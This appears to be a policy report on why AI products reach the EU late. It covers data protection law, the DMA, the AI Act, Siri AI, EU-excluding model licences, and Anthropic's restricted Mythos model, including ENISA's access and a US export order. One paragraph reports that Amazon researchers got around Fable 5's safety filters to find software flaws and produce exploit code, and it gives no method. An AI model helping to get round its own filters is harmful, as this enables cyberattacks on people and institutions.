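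GovAI's summary does not list a funder for the study. GovAI relies largely on philanthropic grants, including large ones from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

### The main cases

When an AI product reaches Europe late or not at all, the company itself has usually held it back. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* collected several of the earlier examples in April 2025. European authorities have rarely blocked an AI product outright. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about a month later. *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (2024) examines that case.

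The table's last column gives the law that best fits the evidence, which is not always one the company named. GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and DMA is the Digital Markets Act.

| First release | Product | What happened in the EU | Company's reason | Law most likely concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Google Bard | 16 weeks late | Talks with regulators | GDPR |
| September 2023 | Meta AI assistant | 18 months late | Irish regulator's objection to training on users' posts | GDPR |
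| February 2024 | Gemini mobile app | 4 months late | None | Probably GDPR |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 71 days late on the website, on time through the API | None | Unclear |
| September 2024 | Llama 3.2 image models | Licence excludes EU developers | Unpredictable regulation | GDPR |
| October 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhone | 5 months late | DMA | DMA |
| November 2024 | Tencent Hunyuan-Large | Licence excludes the EU | None | Unclear |
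| December 2024 | OpenAI's Sora video generator | 81 days late | No law named | Unclear |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Licence excludes EU developers | As for Llama 3.2 | Probably GDPR |
| September 2025 | Gemini in Chrome | Missing in June 2026 | None | GDPR or DMA |
| January 2026 | ChatGPT Health | Missing in April 2026 | None | Unclear |
| January 2026 | Gemini Personal Intelligence | Missing, no date given | None | Probably GDPR |
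| July 2026 (outside the US) | Gemini Spark | Missing in September 2026 | None | Unclear |
| September 2026 | Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | 12 weeks late so far | DMA | DMA |

The evidence for ChatGPT Health is the weakest, since it comes from Delphi Digital, an investment research firm, and not from OpenAI.

### Telling the causes apart

Nine of the 14 cases predate August 2025, when providers' duties for general-purpose models began, so duties already in force cannot explain them. A company might have held a model back because it expected the duties, but older models got extra time to comply, which gave it a reason to launch early instead. Delays also became less common as the Act took effect. GovAI's researchers found that no publicly released model came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. However, the AI Office could not yet fine anyone then, so this finding does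 not show how enforcement affects releases.

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, and Switzerland has a similar law, but neither country has the AI Act or the DMA. OpenAI withheld Sora from the EU, the UK and Switzerland, then released it in all three on the same day, so the AI Act and the DMA aren't needed to explain the delay.

Delays that affect the EU but not the UK are harder to interpret. Google launched Bard in the UK in March 2023, at the same time as in the United States, but in the EU only in July. The authority asking questions was Ireland's data protection regulator, and the EU and UK have nearly the same data protection law, so the delay may reflect different enforcement rather than a law that only the EU has. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes the gap between the EU and the UK to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification there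 of how the rules apply to language models.

It also matters whether the missing product is a model or a feature built on one. Gemini Personal Intelligence lets Google's assistant draw on a user's emails, photos and other data. *Google Gemini Personal Intelligence is now rolling out globally* (Richards, 2026) reported that Google extended it to subscribers worldwide in April 2026, except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Switzerland and the UK. The feature works with every model in the Gemini app's menu, according to Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*. If Google already sells those models in Europe, the AI Act's duties for them already apply, so withholding the feature saves it very little work under Chapter V. Google also excludes Nigeria, which is not covered by EU law but has its own data protection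 law. A feature that reads private email could easily conflict with such laws.

It is less clear why Gemini in Chrome, which summarises web pages and helps with tasks in the browser, is absent from Europe. Google's *Gemini in Chrome expands to more languages and regions* (2026) announced its arrival in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Engadget's *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* attributes the European absence to the GDPR, but that is Engadget's explanation, not Google's. The Commission has also designated Chrome under the DMA, so Google may be wary of having to open the same functions to rivals.

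It is also unclear why Google left Europe out of its rollout of Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a person's browser and logged-in accounts to arrange a viewing or start booking a flight. Spark reached more than 160 countries in July 2026 but not the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria, according to The Next Web's *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (2026). The Commission was due to decide that month how Google must open Android to other companies' AI services, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026). That timing suggests the DMA was the reason, although the list of excluded countries points to data protection law. Google may simply treat Europe as one region and release products there only once they comply with the strictest law in any of its countries.

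Of the 14 cases sorted this way, six point to data protection law, two point to the DMA, and six remain uncertain. None points clearly to the AI Act or to copyright. Some of the uncertain cases may be ordinary commercial choices, since companies often try a feature at home first. Copyright could become more important, as the EU is reviewing its copyright rules for AI. Markeviciute (2026) warns in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that rigid new rules could make the most advanced models harder to get.

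### Siri AI on the iPhone and the Mac

Siri AI, the new version of Apple's voice assistant, comes close to a natural experiment. Apple presented it on 8 June 2026 and announced that day that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it that autumn. Twelve weeks after Apple released its new software on 14 September, Siri AI was still available in the EU only on Macs, according to trend.at's *KI-Siri* (2026).

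In the EU, Siri AI is available on the Mac but not on the iPhone. The GDPR and the AI Act can't explain this difference, because they apply to an assistant on either device. The DMA could explain it, because the Commission has designated the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, while *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) points out that the Mac's falls outside the law. The list of excluded countries is also consistent with this explanation. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) names the 27 member states but not Norway or Iceland, where the GDPR also applies.

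Under the DMA, Apple must give other companies' assistants access to the same phone functions as Siri. If Siri AI can read messages and act inside other apps, rivals must be able to do so too, with the user's consent. Apple argues this would expose private data, because security researchers have shown that attackers could hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, designed to let rivals use Siri's functions safely. Under this plan, Apple would have launched Siri AI at once and introduced the intermediary over 18 months.

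The Commission describes the same proposal as a request for an exemption of at least 18 months. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that Apple alone decided to withhold the product, and he compared an exemption to a police officer excusing a driver from the speed limit, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). The Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* adds that a head start could entrench Apple in a market that is only now forming.

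Both accounts are partly right. The DMA does not ban Siri AI, but Apple could not lawfully launch it on the terms it wanted. Apple's security concern is also legally relevant, because the law allows measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the operating system. Without the technical details that Apple gave the Commission, outsiders can't tell whether the intermediary would meet that standard or why rivals would have to wait 18 months for it.

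### Licences that exclude the EU

Developers of open-weight models can exclude Europe in the licence, but the Act may still apply to them if people there can download the model. The licence for Meta's Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, withholds rights to its image-capable models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. Llama 4's licence has the same clause. Both licences allow Europeans to use products that other companies build on the models.

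Under the clause, a start-up in Lyon may not build a photo-search app on Llama 4, but an American competitor may build one and sell it there. It restricts European developers much more than European consumers.

Meta said in July 2024 that it was holding back such models because Europe's regulatory environment was unpredictable, and that its concern was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Its release of the text model Llama 3.1 405B that same month supports this explanation. Meta offered the model to Europeans without any such clause, although it had used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, well above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If Meta had been trying to avoid the Act's heaviest duties, it would have withheld that model first.

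The Chinese company Tencent went further and excluded the EU entirely from its November 2024 licence for Hunyuan-Large. Its licences for several later Hunyuan models also exclude the UK and South Korea. Tencent has not explained why. The AI Act could be the reason for excluding the EU, but the UK has no such law. All three places have strict data protection laws, but so do Japan and Switzerland, which Tencent did not exclude.

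### The leading developers in 2026

GovAI's count excludes xAI and ends in May 2026, so it omits newer flagships such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's Muse Wonder. Up to then, the four companies it covers had released all of that year's public models in Europe on time, though their records otherwise differ.

OpenAI held back Sora and, it seems, ChatGPT Health from Europe. Both are products built around a model. The GDPR gives health data special protection, which may explain the case of ChatGPT Health.

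**Anthropic** has no comparable gap caused by European rules in 2026. Its largest interruption came when US export controls led it to pull its widely available model Fable. GovAI's researchers think American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation.

**Google** has the most missing features, and it has also been slow to offer European hosting, a delay that a count of releases does not capture. In a thread on its developer forum, *Gemini 3.x models in european locations*, customers complained that they could use the new models only through a "global" setting and could not choose to run them in European data centres. Google had offered that choice for the previous generation within about two months. A model without European hosting is effectively unavailable to a bank that must keep its data in the EU.

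Meta has the worst record of the four companies, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and 15% in the UK. It gave away many of its models, so it had little direct revenue to lose by not releasing them in Europe.

In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train **xAI**'s Grok models, as Slaughter and May noted. Such an inquiry can affect what a company later decides to release, but it is not itself a delay.

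### Lost tools or bargaining tactics

This record can be read as evidence that European rules deprive people of useful products. John Lidiard, a GovAI researcher, told Markeviciute that policymakers should count delays among a regulation's drawbacks. The figures partly support him. Regulation was the main cause of 82% of the delays, and the UK did better than the EU with almost the same data protection law, which suggests that the EU could have avoided some delays without giving up the protection. The decline over time also suggests this, since GovAI's researchers think it may partly reflect clearer guidance from regulators.

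A count of delays, however, leaves out the benefits of regulation. Meta AI came 18 months late partly because a regulator questioned Meta's use of people's posts for training, and some of those people presumably welcomed the scrutiny. The DMA's rules on assistants are meant to give iPhone owners a choice that Apple would otherwise make for them. Civil society groups make a similar argument about safety, according to TechRepublic.

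The other explanation is that companies delay products to put pressure on the EU. Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple, suspects that the company hopes frustrated customers will push the Commission to change its position. He said in October that Siri AI would reach the EU in another five months at best. Apple has not confirmed his assessment (van Genabith, 2026, *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) had already asked whether the first Apple Intelligence delay was strategic.

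Apple has something to bargain for. In September 2025, nine months before it announced the Siri delay, Apple (2025) asked the Commission to repeal the DMA. Withholding Siri AI is also a cheap way to apply pressure. A model developer that skips Europe for three months loses that quarter's sales, but Apple still sells iPhones there without the feature. Google's European subscribers likewise pay the same price for a plan without Spark. This difference in lost sales may explain why companies delay or withhold features so much more often than flagship models.

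None of this proves that Apple is bluffing about security. The bargaining theory does not fit Google well, because a company that wanted to turn its customers against a law would tell them which law to blame, and Google has given no reason for withholding Spark. Meta is somewhere between the two, since it complained publicly about European regulation, but over a real dispute about training data.

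It is easier to show that companies blame the wrong law, though journalists do so just as much. TechRepublic, for example, attributes delays to "EU AI rules" in a headline, but the cases it lists mostly concern data protection or the DMA, and all of them came before the AI Act's duties for models took effect. Weakening the AI Act would not have brought any of those products to Europe sooner.

### What a delay costs users

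Developers now replace their leading models so often that a short delay can take up much of the time before a model is replaced. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 4 March 2024 and a better model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 108 days later. People in the EU couldn't use Opus on Anthropic's website until 71 days after its release, which left 37 days before Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced it.

The loss is still smaller than this suggests, because most people can use something else in the meantime. Suppose a new model saves a programmer in Warsaw five hours a week and the best one already available saves four. She then loses ten hours over a ten-week delay, rather than fifty. If every new model came ten weeks late, she would lose about ten hours with each generation and would always be ten weeks behind a competitor in Boston.

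Features can be harder to replace. iPhone owners in the EU can install a rival chatbot, but it can't search their messages and act across their apps as Siri AI can, because Apple controls that access. They lose nearly the full value of the feature until Apple and the Commission agree.

Businesses can also lose customers outside Europe. Apple said in its June notice that app developers in the EU would not be able to test the new Siri functions for their iPhone apps. A Berlin company that sells a travel app mainly to Americans would have had to prepare for Siri AI without trying it, while its American competitors could test their apps for months.

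## Who got the models that were held back

Apple and Google kept some products out of Europe after releasing them in the US. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from most Americans too. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a version of it by September 2026, five months after Anthropic first presented the model.

### Anthropic picks its partners

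Anthropic presented Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Defenders can also use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers find them, so Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, in which approved organisations use it to check important software.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, all based in the United States, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in credits for use of the model.

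By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Europeans benefited indirectly, because they use software from many of these companies. But a European bank or ministry outside the programme could not use the model to look for flaws in its own systems. Anthropic chose the partners, and no EU law governed that choice.

### Europe asks, and OpenAI makes an offer

The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on, while no European institution could see the findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen asking for ENISA to have access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Parliament's internal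 market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

Officials at the hearing on 6 May were calmer than the politicians. Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, said talks with Anthropic had not yet led to access, and warned that other models would soon have similar abilities. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already successfully repairing flaws with less sophisticated models, IAPP reported. The loss is therefore smaller than some feared, but companies would still be at risk if an attacker got a model that finds flaws the weaker ones miss.

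George Osborne, the former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. ENISA later received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026). The offer was voluntary, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to make it, since it could present itself as the more helpful supplier while its rival was refusing.

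Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June the company announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of collaboration with groups including the US government before this expansion.

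### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters to block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order included its foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which limit the goods and technology foreigners may receive. Letting a foreigner use a controlled technology in the United States can count as an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable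 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The order did not bar American citizens, but Anthropic switched both versions off for everyone because it had to comply at once and had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. A company whose software used Fable 5 had to switch to another model that night, whether it was in Frankfurt or Chicago.

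The government's letter gave no details of its concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. The researchers got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code.

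If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep dangerous abilities from attackers. But the company was defending its own product, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders compare the two accounts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers suspected a political motive. President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

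### Access returns in stages

The US government first restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, on 26 June. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, after an absence of nearly three weeks. Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5, and the company said it was coordinating with the government on when they could have it.

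The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised selected government bodies earlier pre-release access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for their tests. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless coding requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8.

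A programmer in Warsaw therefore got Fable 5 back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic had developed with the US government. US action had changed a product used in the EU, much as EU rules change products elsewhere through the Brussels effect. The US government did this in 18 days, using a power to stop exports immediately that the AI Office does not have.

The episode changed the tone in the European Parliament. When Anthropic appeared before the internal market committee on 14 July, the Dutch member Dirk Gotink said the transatlantic partnership was perhaps "not as solid as we always expected". White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that others were annoyed that Anthropic had sent a member of its technical staff instead of the head of public policy they had asked for.

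### Whether ENISA got Mythos in June or September

Press reports disagree about when the EU got access. On 1 June Techzine reported that Anthropic was giving ENISA access. In July *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the agency had already "gained restricted access". Yet on 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was "now testing it", according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

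The accounts mostly agree if Anthropic offered ENISA access in June and ENISA was using the model by September. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency had no active access. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the two sides still had to agree on terms and on a framework for "secure access". Anthropic required each new Glasswing partner to meet its security requirements before using the model, so an organisation could be in the programme for some time without access.

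The July report may refer to ENISA's place in the programme, or the agency may have briefly used Mythos Preview, the older version. No official statement before September confirms that ENISA used any version.

The wait looks like this when divided by what stood in the way:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Main obstacle | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April to 31 May | 54 | Anthropic had not offered access | Anthropic |
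| 31 May to 12 June | 12 | No agreement on terms and security | Anthropic and the EU |
| 12 to 30 June | 18 | US export order | US government |
| 30 June to 10 September | Up to 72 | Terms, security and Anthropic's talks with Washington about foreign partners | All three |

The total is 156 days, or about five months. The three-month delay mentioned in reports starts in June. The last period may be shorter than 72 days, because the Commission announced the access without saying when it began.

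The export order was in force for only 18 of the 102 days after Anthropic's offer. It named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic said that it did not affect the company's other models. The offer, made in May, must have concerned Mythos Preview. Negotiations probably delayed ENISA more than the order did. However, Anthropic continued to discuss foreign partners with the US government after the order ended, so the government may have influenced the timing for much longer than 18 days.

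Some of the delay was also reasonable. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and anyone who stole ENISA's login could have used the model for an attack. The agency needed secure access, which Anthropic could not fully provide from California.

ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, and in September it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Next Web notes that neither side has disclosed exactly which configuration the agency is testing. If it has more filters than the version an American partner uses, it may appear less dangerous. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.2 in November, and by early December there was no public sign that ENISA had received it.

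OpenAI moved faster, and ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, since OpenAI was releasing Astra anyway, while Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the general public. ENISA had already worked with OpenAI on an earlier cyber model, which probably made the second agreement easier.

### How the UK and American organisations fared

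The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was among the first organisations outside the United States to examine Mythos. It found that Mythos Preview completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The UK had access to inspect two of these models while ENISA was still negotiating access to its first.

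Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred the British institute because it has no regulatory power. The institute can tell a company that a filter is weak, but it cannot fine the company or have the model withdrawn. If Bertuzzi is right, the Act's enforcement powers may make it harder for the EU to get voluntary early access, because a developer that shows a regulator an unfinished model may be handing over evidence against itself.

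Another plausible reason is that the British institute has more experience of testing frontier models, and a developer gains more from a skilled tester than from one still learning. ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules for models either, though its findings could presumably reach the AI Office. It still waited five months for Anthropic but only about a week for Astra, and a general fear of European regulators would not explain that difference.

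Despite friendly relations, the American order covered British citizens like all other foreigners. The institute also did not have the newest model, Mythos 5.1, in September, according to an insider cited by Techzine.

American organisations had the best access throughout. They were the first to get it in April and, with Washington's approval, again in June. This is partly because Anthropic looks for partners whose code is so widely used that, in most cases, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many such companies are American, so even a selection that ignored nationality would have favoured the United States. By September the programme had grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO, whose members include most EU countries.

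The approval on 26 June, by contrast, depended on location. A power company in Ohio could be in the first group, but one in Bavaria could not, even if its security was as good and its software as old. Anthropic also promised the US government early testing, a promise that neither ENISA nor the AI Office is known to have received.

### What the AI Act could and could not do

The Act gave the EU some influence over these models from August 2026, but it did not cover most of what European governments wanted in the spring.

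| What Europe might want | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| The AI Office tests a systemic-risk model on the EU market | A right to demand access since 2 August 2026, with fines for refusal |
| The AI Office tests a model that nobody has offered in the EU | Disputed |
| A developer restricts or withdraws a dangerous model | The Commission can request this and fine a developer that refuses |
| A hospital uses a restricted model to find flaws in its network | No right to access |
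| A developer includes Europeans among its first partners | No duty to do so |
| A foreign government lifts an export order | No power over that government |

The Commission's strongest tool, a request to restrict or withdraw a model, would not have helped anyone trying to obtain Mythos. The Act was not designed for cases where the developer is more cautious about releasing a model than European governments would like.

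In May, Regnier promised that the Commission would get Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August. The promise had a weak legal basis at the time because only Mythos Preview existed, its launch partners were all American, and Anthropic could argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market.

The release of Fable 5 in June made the case much stronger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Fable 5 is on sale in Europe. The Commission could use its rule on versions from one pre-training run to argue that Mythos 5 had entered the EU market along with Fable 5. From August, the AI Office could have demanded to test the model with its safeguards off, even if Anthropic had not given Mythos 5 to any European customer.

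That would still have been inspection access. The AI Office could have checked whether Anthropic was managing the model's risks, but ENISA could not have relied on the same demand to use the model to search European power grids for flaws. The Commission says that testing a model's risks and testing its usefulness to defenders require different skills and resources.

The promise would also have depended on Washington. If the export order had still been in force in August and the AI Office had demanded Mythos 5, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to comply with both the EU and the US, because the office's testers are foreign nationals. Without one, Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, since it has its headquarters in the US and risked penalties there. The AI Office could then have fined the company but still not have seen the model.

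Events did not test the promise. ENISA's access became public 39 days after the powers began, but Anthropic had made its offer two months before they began. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and has not announced a formal evaluation of the model. The Next Web nevertheless presents the access as an early example of the oversight that the Act was designed to create.

The approaching deadline may still have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. Sioli had reminded Parliament in May that Anthropic would come under her office's authority in August, and a company that expects years of supervision has a reason to cooperate. The deadline's effect is hard to separate from that of other pressures that spring, including OpenAI's rival offer and complaints from finance ministers. Regnier's statement now has a reasonable legal basis for models related to one on sale in Europe,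 but there is no evidence that ENISA got Mythos because of the August powers.

### The Action Plan of July 2026

The European Commission responded to the wider problem on 7 July, six days after Fable 5 returned, with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the plan, the Commission complains that the availability of such models often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". Three of the plan's measures concern access and testing.

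The main measure is a European blueprint for structured access, due by the end of 2026. The Commission and ENISA are to write guidance on how developers can give European organisations access to restricted models. It should set criteria for public authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, explain how to identify eligible organisations, and specify the security they need. Developers would also be encouraged to give early notice of planned access programmes.

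This could spare an electricity operator in Portugal some of the uncertainty that slowed ENISA. The operator would know which security measures to put in place before applying, and the developer would not have to invent its own test for each European applicant. But the blueprint creates no new obligations, so a developer could agree that the operator meets every criterion and still refuse access.

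Bertuzzi accurately describes the plan as mostly recommendations, along with an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. But requiring developers to supply their models would have serious problems too. Each additional user of a model like Mythos 5 is another possible source of theft or misuse, so forcing a developer to admit more users could increase the danger that restricted access is meant to limit. Such a law would also not have helped in June, when the US government prohibited the supply.

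Under the plan, the blueprint should include measures for cases in which a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, but the Commission has not yet explained what these would be. It could advise hospitals and grid operators to keep a second supplier ready, though nothing in the blueprint could restore access to a model that runs on American computers. The Commission will also consider buying access jointly with member states, which might give small countries more bargaining power than they have alone.

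ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, are to provide a secure testing platform, also by the end of 2026. Organisations could use it to test how well a model finds and repairs flaws in a simulated power grid or hospital network, without risking the real one. They must arrange their own access to the model and pay their own costs. If the Portuguese operator has no Mythos account, it could safely test other models on the platform, but the platform would not help it get access to Mythos.

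The third measure is a new EU capacity for independent model evaluation, which the Commission expects to be operating in 2027. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Developers could use the European evaluators to meet the Code of Practice's requirement for outside testing, and would include the results in their Model Reports to the AI Office. The evaluators would not certify that a model complies with the Act.

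Their appeal to developers may depend on how separate they seem from the AI Office. The Commission wants the new capacity to support its regulatory work, which could put off companies that like the British institute because it has no regulatory role. High technical quality would help, as would starting early, because developers get used to trusting particular organisations with unreleased models.

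Progress since July has been modest. That month, Sioli told Parliament that the blueprint would be important for the EU's relationship with developers and for the choice of "trusted users". In September, the testing platform was still due by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published the blueprint, but its own deadline is the end of the month.

ENISA's agreement with Anthropic is a useful case for the blueprint, especially because it shows how quickly such agreements go out of date. Anthropic introduced two newer versions of Mythos within five months of Mythos 5. If ENISA has to negotiate for each version separately, and each negotiation takes even half as long as the first, it will usually be testing a model that American defenders have already replaced. An agreement that automatically covered successors would help European defenders more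 than a faster decision on any single model.

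## Whether the rules reduce or deepen Europe's dependence

ENISA got access to Mythos 5, but it needed Anthropic's permission and, for a time, the US government's as well. The EU also relies on other countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). How risky this is depends on where the supply comes from, who can cut it off, and how quickly the buyer could switch to another supplier.

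Suppose a software company in Lyon needs a model for a program that reads insurance claims. Its position depends on how it gets the model:

| Source of the model | Where the supply comes from | How quickly the company could switch | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model through an API | United States | Within days, if its software allows this and another model is good enough | The developer or the US government |
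| Chinese open-weight model on a rented American cloud | China for the model, United States for the computers | It can move its copy to another cloud | The cloud company or the US government |
| Chinese open-weight model on its own servers | China for the model | It can keep its copy for as long as it likes | Nobody, though the developer can stop publishing new versions |
| Mistral model through Mistral's API | France for the model | As for the American API | Mistral |

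In all four cases the model probably runs on American-designed chips. A ban on selling new chips to Europe would not stop the servers already there, but it would make them hard to expand or replace.

In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide. The US government also imposed and then withdrew restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. If the Lyon company had been running a Chinese model on its own servers, neither decision would have affected its product.

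### Models, computing power and cloud services

The Record notes that no frontier laboratory has its headquarters in the EU. France's Mistral AI comes closest. The Innovator's *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, an article on a report by the think tank The Future Society, describes Mistral as the only European developer that public trackers follow alongside the American leaders. Mistral trails them on nearly every measure, including capabilities and active users. The Canadian company Cohere acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha, another European signatory of the Code of Practice, in April 2026.

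*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimated that European models were six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones. Mistral's smaller user base could make the gap harder to close, because developers use customer feedback to improve their models.

Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier. Stanford measured a gap of only 2.7% in March 2026. Many of them also publish their models' weights, and the most capable open models are "overwhelmingly non-European", according to ePotentia's *The gaps in Europe's Frontier AI Strategy*. A European company that wants a strong model it can keep will therefore often choose a Chinese one. The company then faces little risk from an American export order, but it still relies on a foreign developer for the next version.

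A lag of six to twelve months matters little to an insurer that uses a model to read claims, but it matters more to a bank's security team, because attackers with a newer model may find flaws that the bank's older model misses.

Europe is further behind in computing power. The EU has 4.8% of the world's supercomputer performance for AI, against 74.4% for the United States and 14.1% for China, The Innovator reports. The EU and participating countries buy public supercomputers jointly through a body called EuroHPC JU. Germany's JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second European machine of that class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But scientists share these machines, while a large American developer can use most of its chips for its own models.

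European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017 to about 15%, according to Commission figures in The Record. Three foreign companies have more than 70%. The Innovator puts the three American leaders' share at around 65%. The sources may be using different years or different definitions of the market. Either way, a European model may well reach its customers through an American company's computers.

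### The argument that the Act makes things worse

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's turnover than of a large one's. In the earlier example, compliance cost a developer €50 million a year, or 0.25% of its €20 billion turnover. A European rival with a turnover of €500 million would spend 10% of it on the same work. Rules aimed mainly at American companies could therefore help those companies keep their lead.

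A European developer also has fewer ways to avoid the cost of compliance. An American company can launch at home and postpone its European release until the paperwork is ready. A developer in Paris probably has its first customers in the EU, so the same delay would postpone most of its sales.

Uncertainty about the rules could deter investment even where the costs are modest. Suppose an investor is considering funding a European model that will take 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The model's provider would have systemic-risk duties under the present threshold but probably not if the Commission raised it to 10^26, and the Commission has not said whether it will. Bruegel has called for shortening the Act's "regulatory uncertainty horizon" as much as possible, and for a larger European venture capital market.

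The company ePotentia, which applied to join the AI Office's forum of frontier AI experts, warns that small firms may choose a weaker European model because compliance is easier. An American competitor could build on the best open model without the same regulatory work and sell a better product. If ePotentia is right, the Act makes European products less competitive but reduces their reliance on foreign models. The company wants public investment in shared testing tools, rather than weaker rules, so that small firms can comply whichever model they use.

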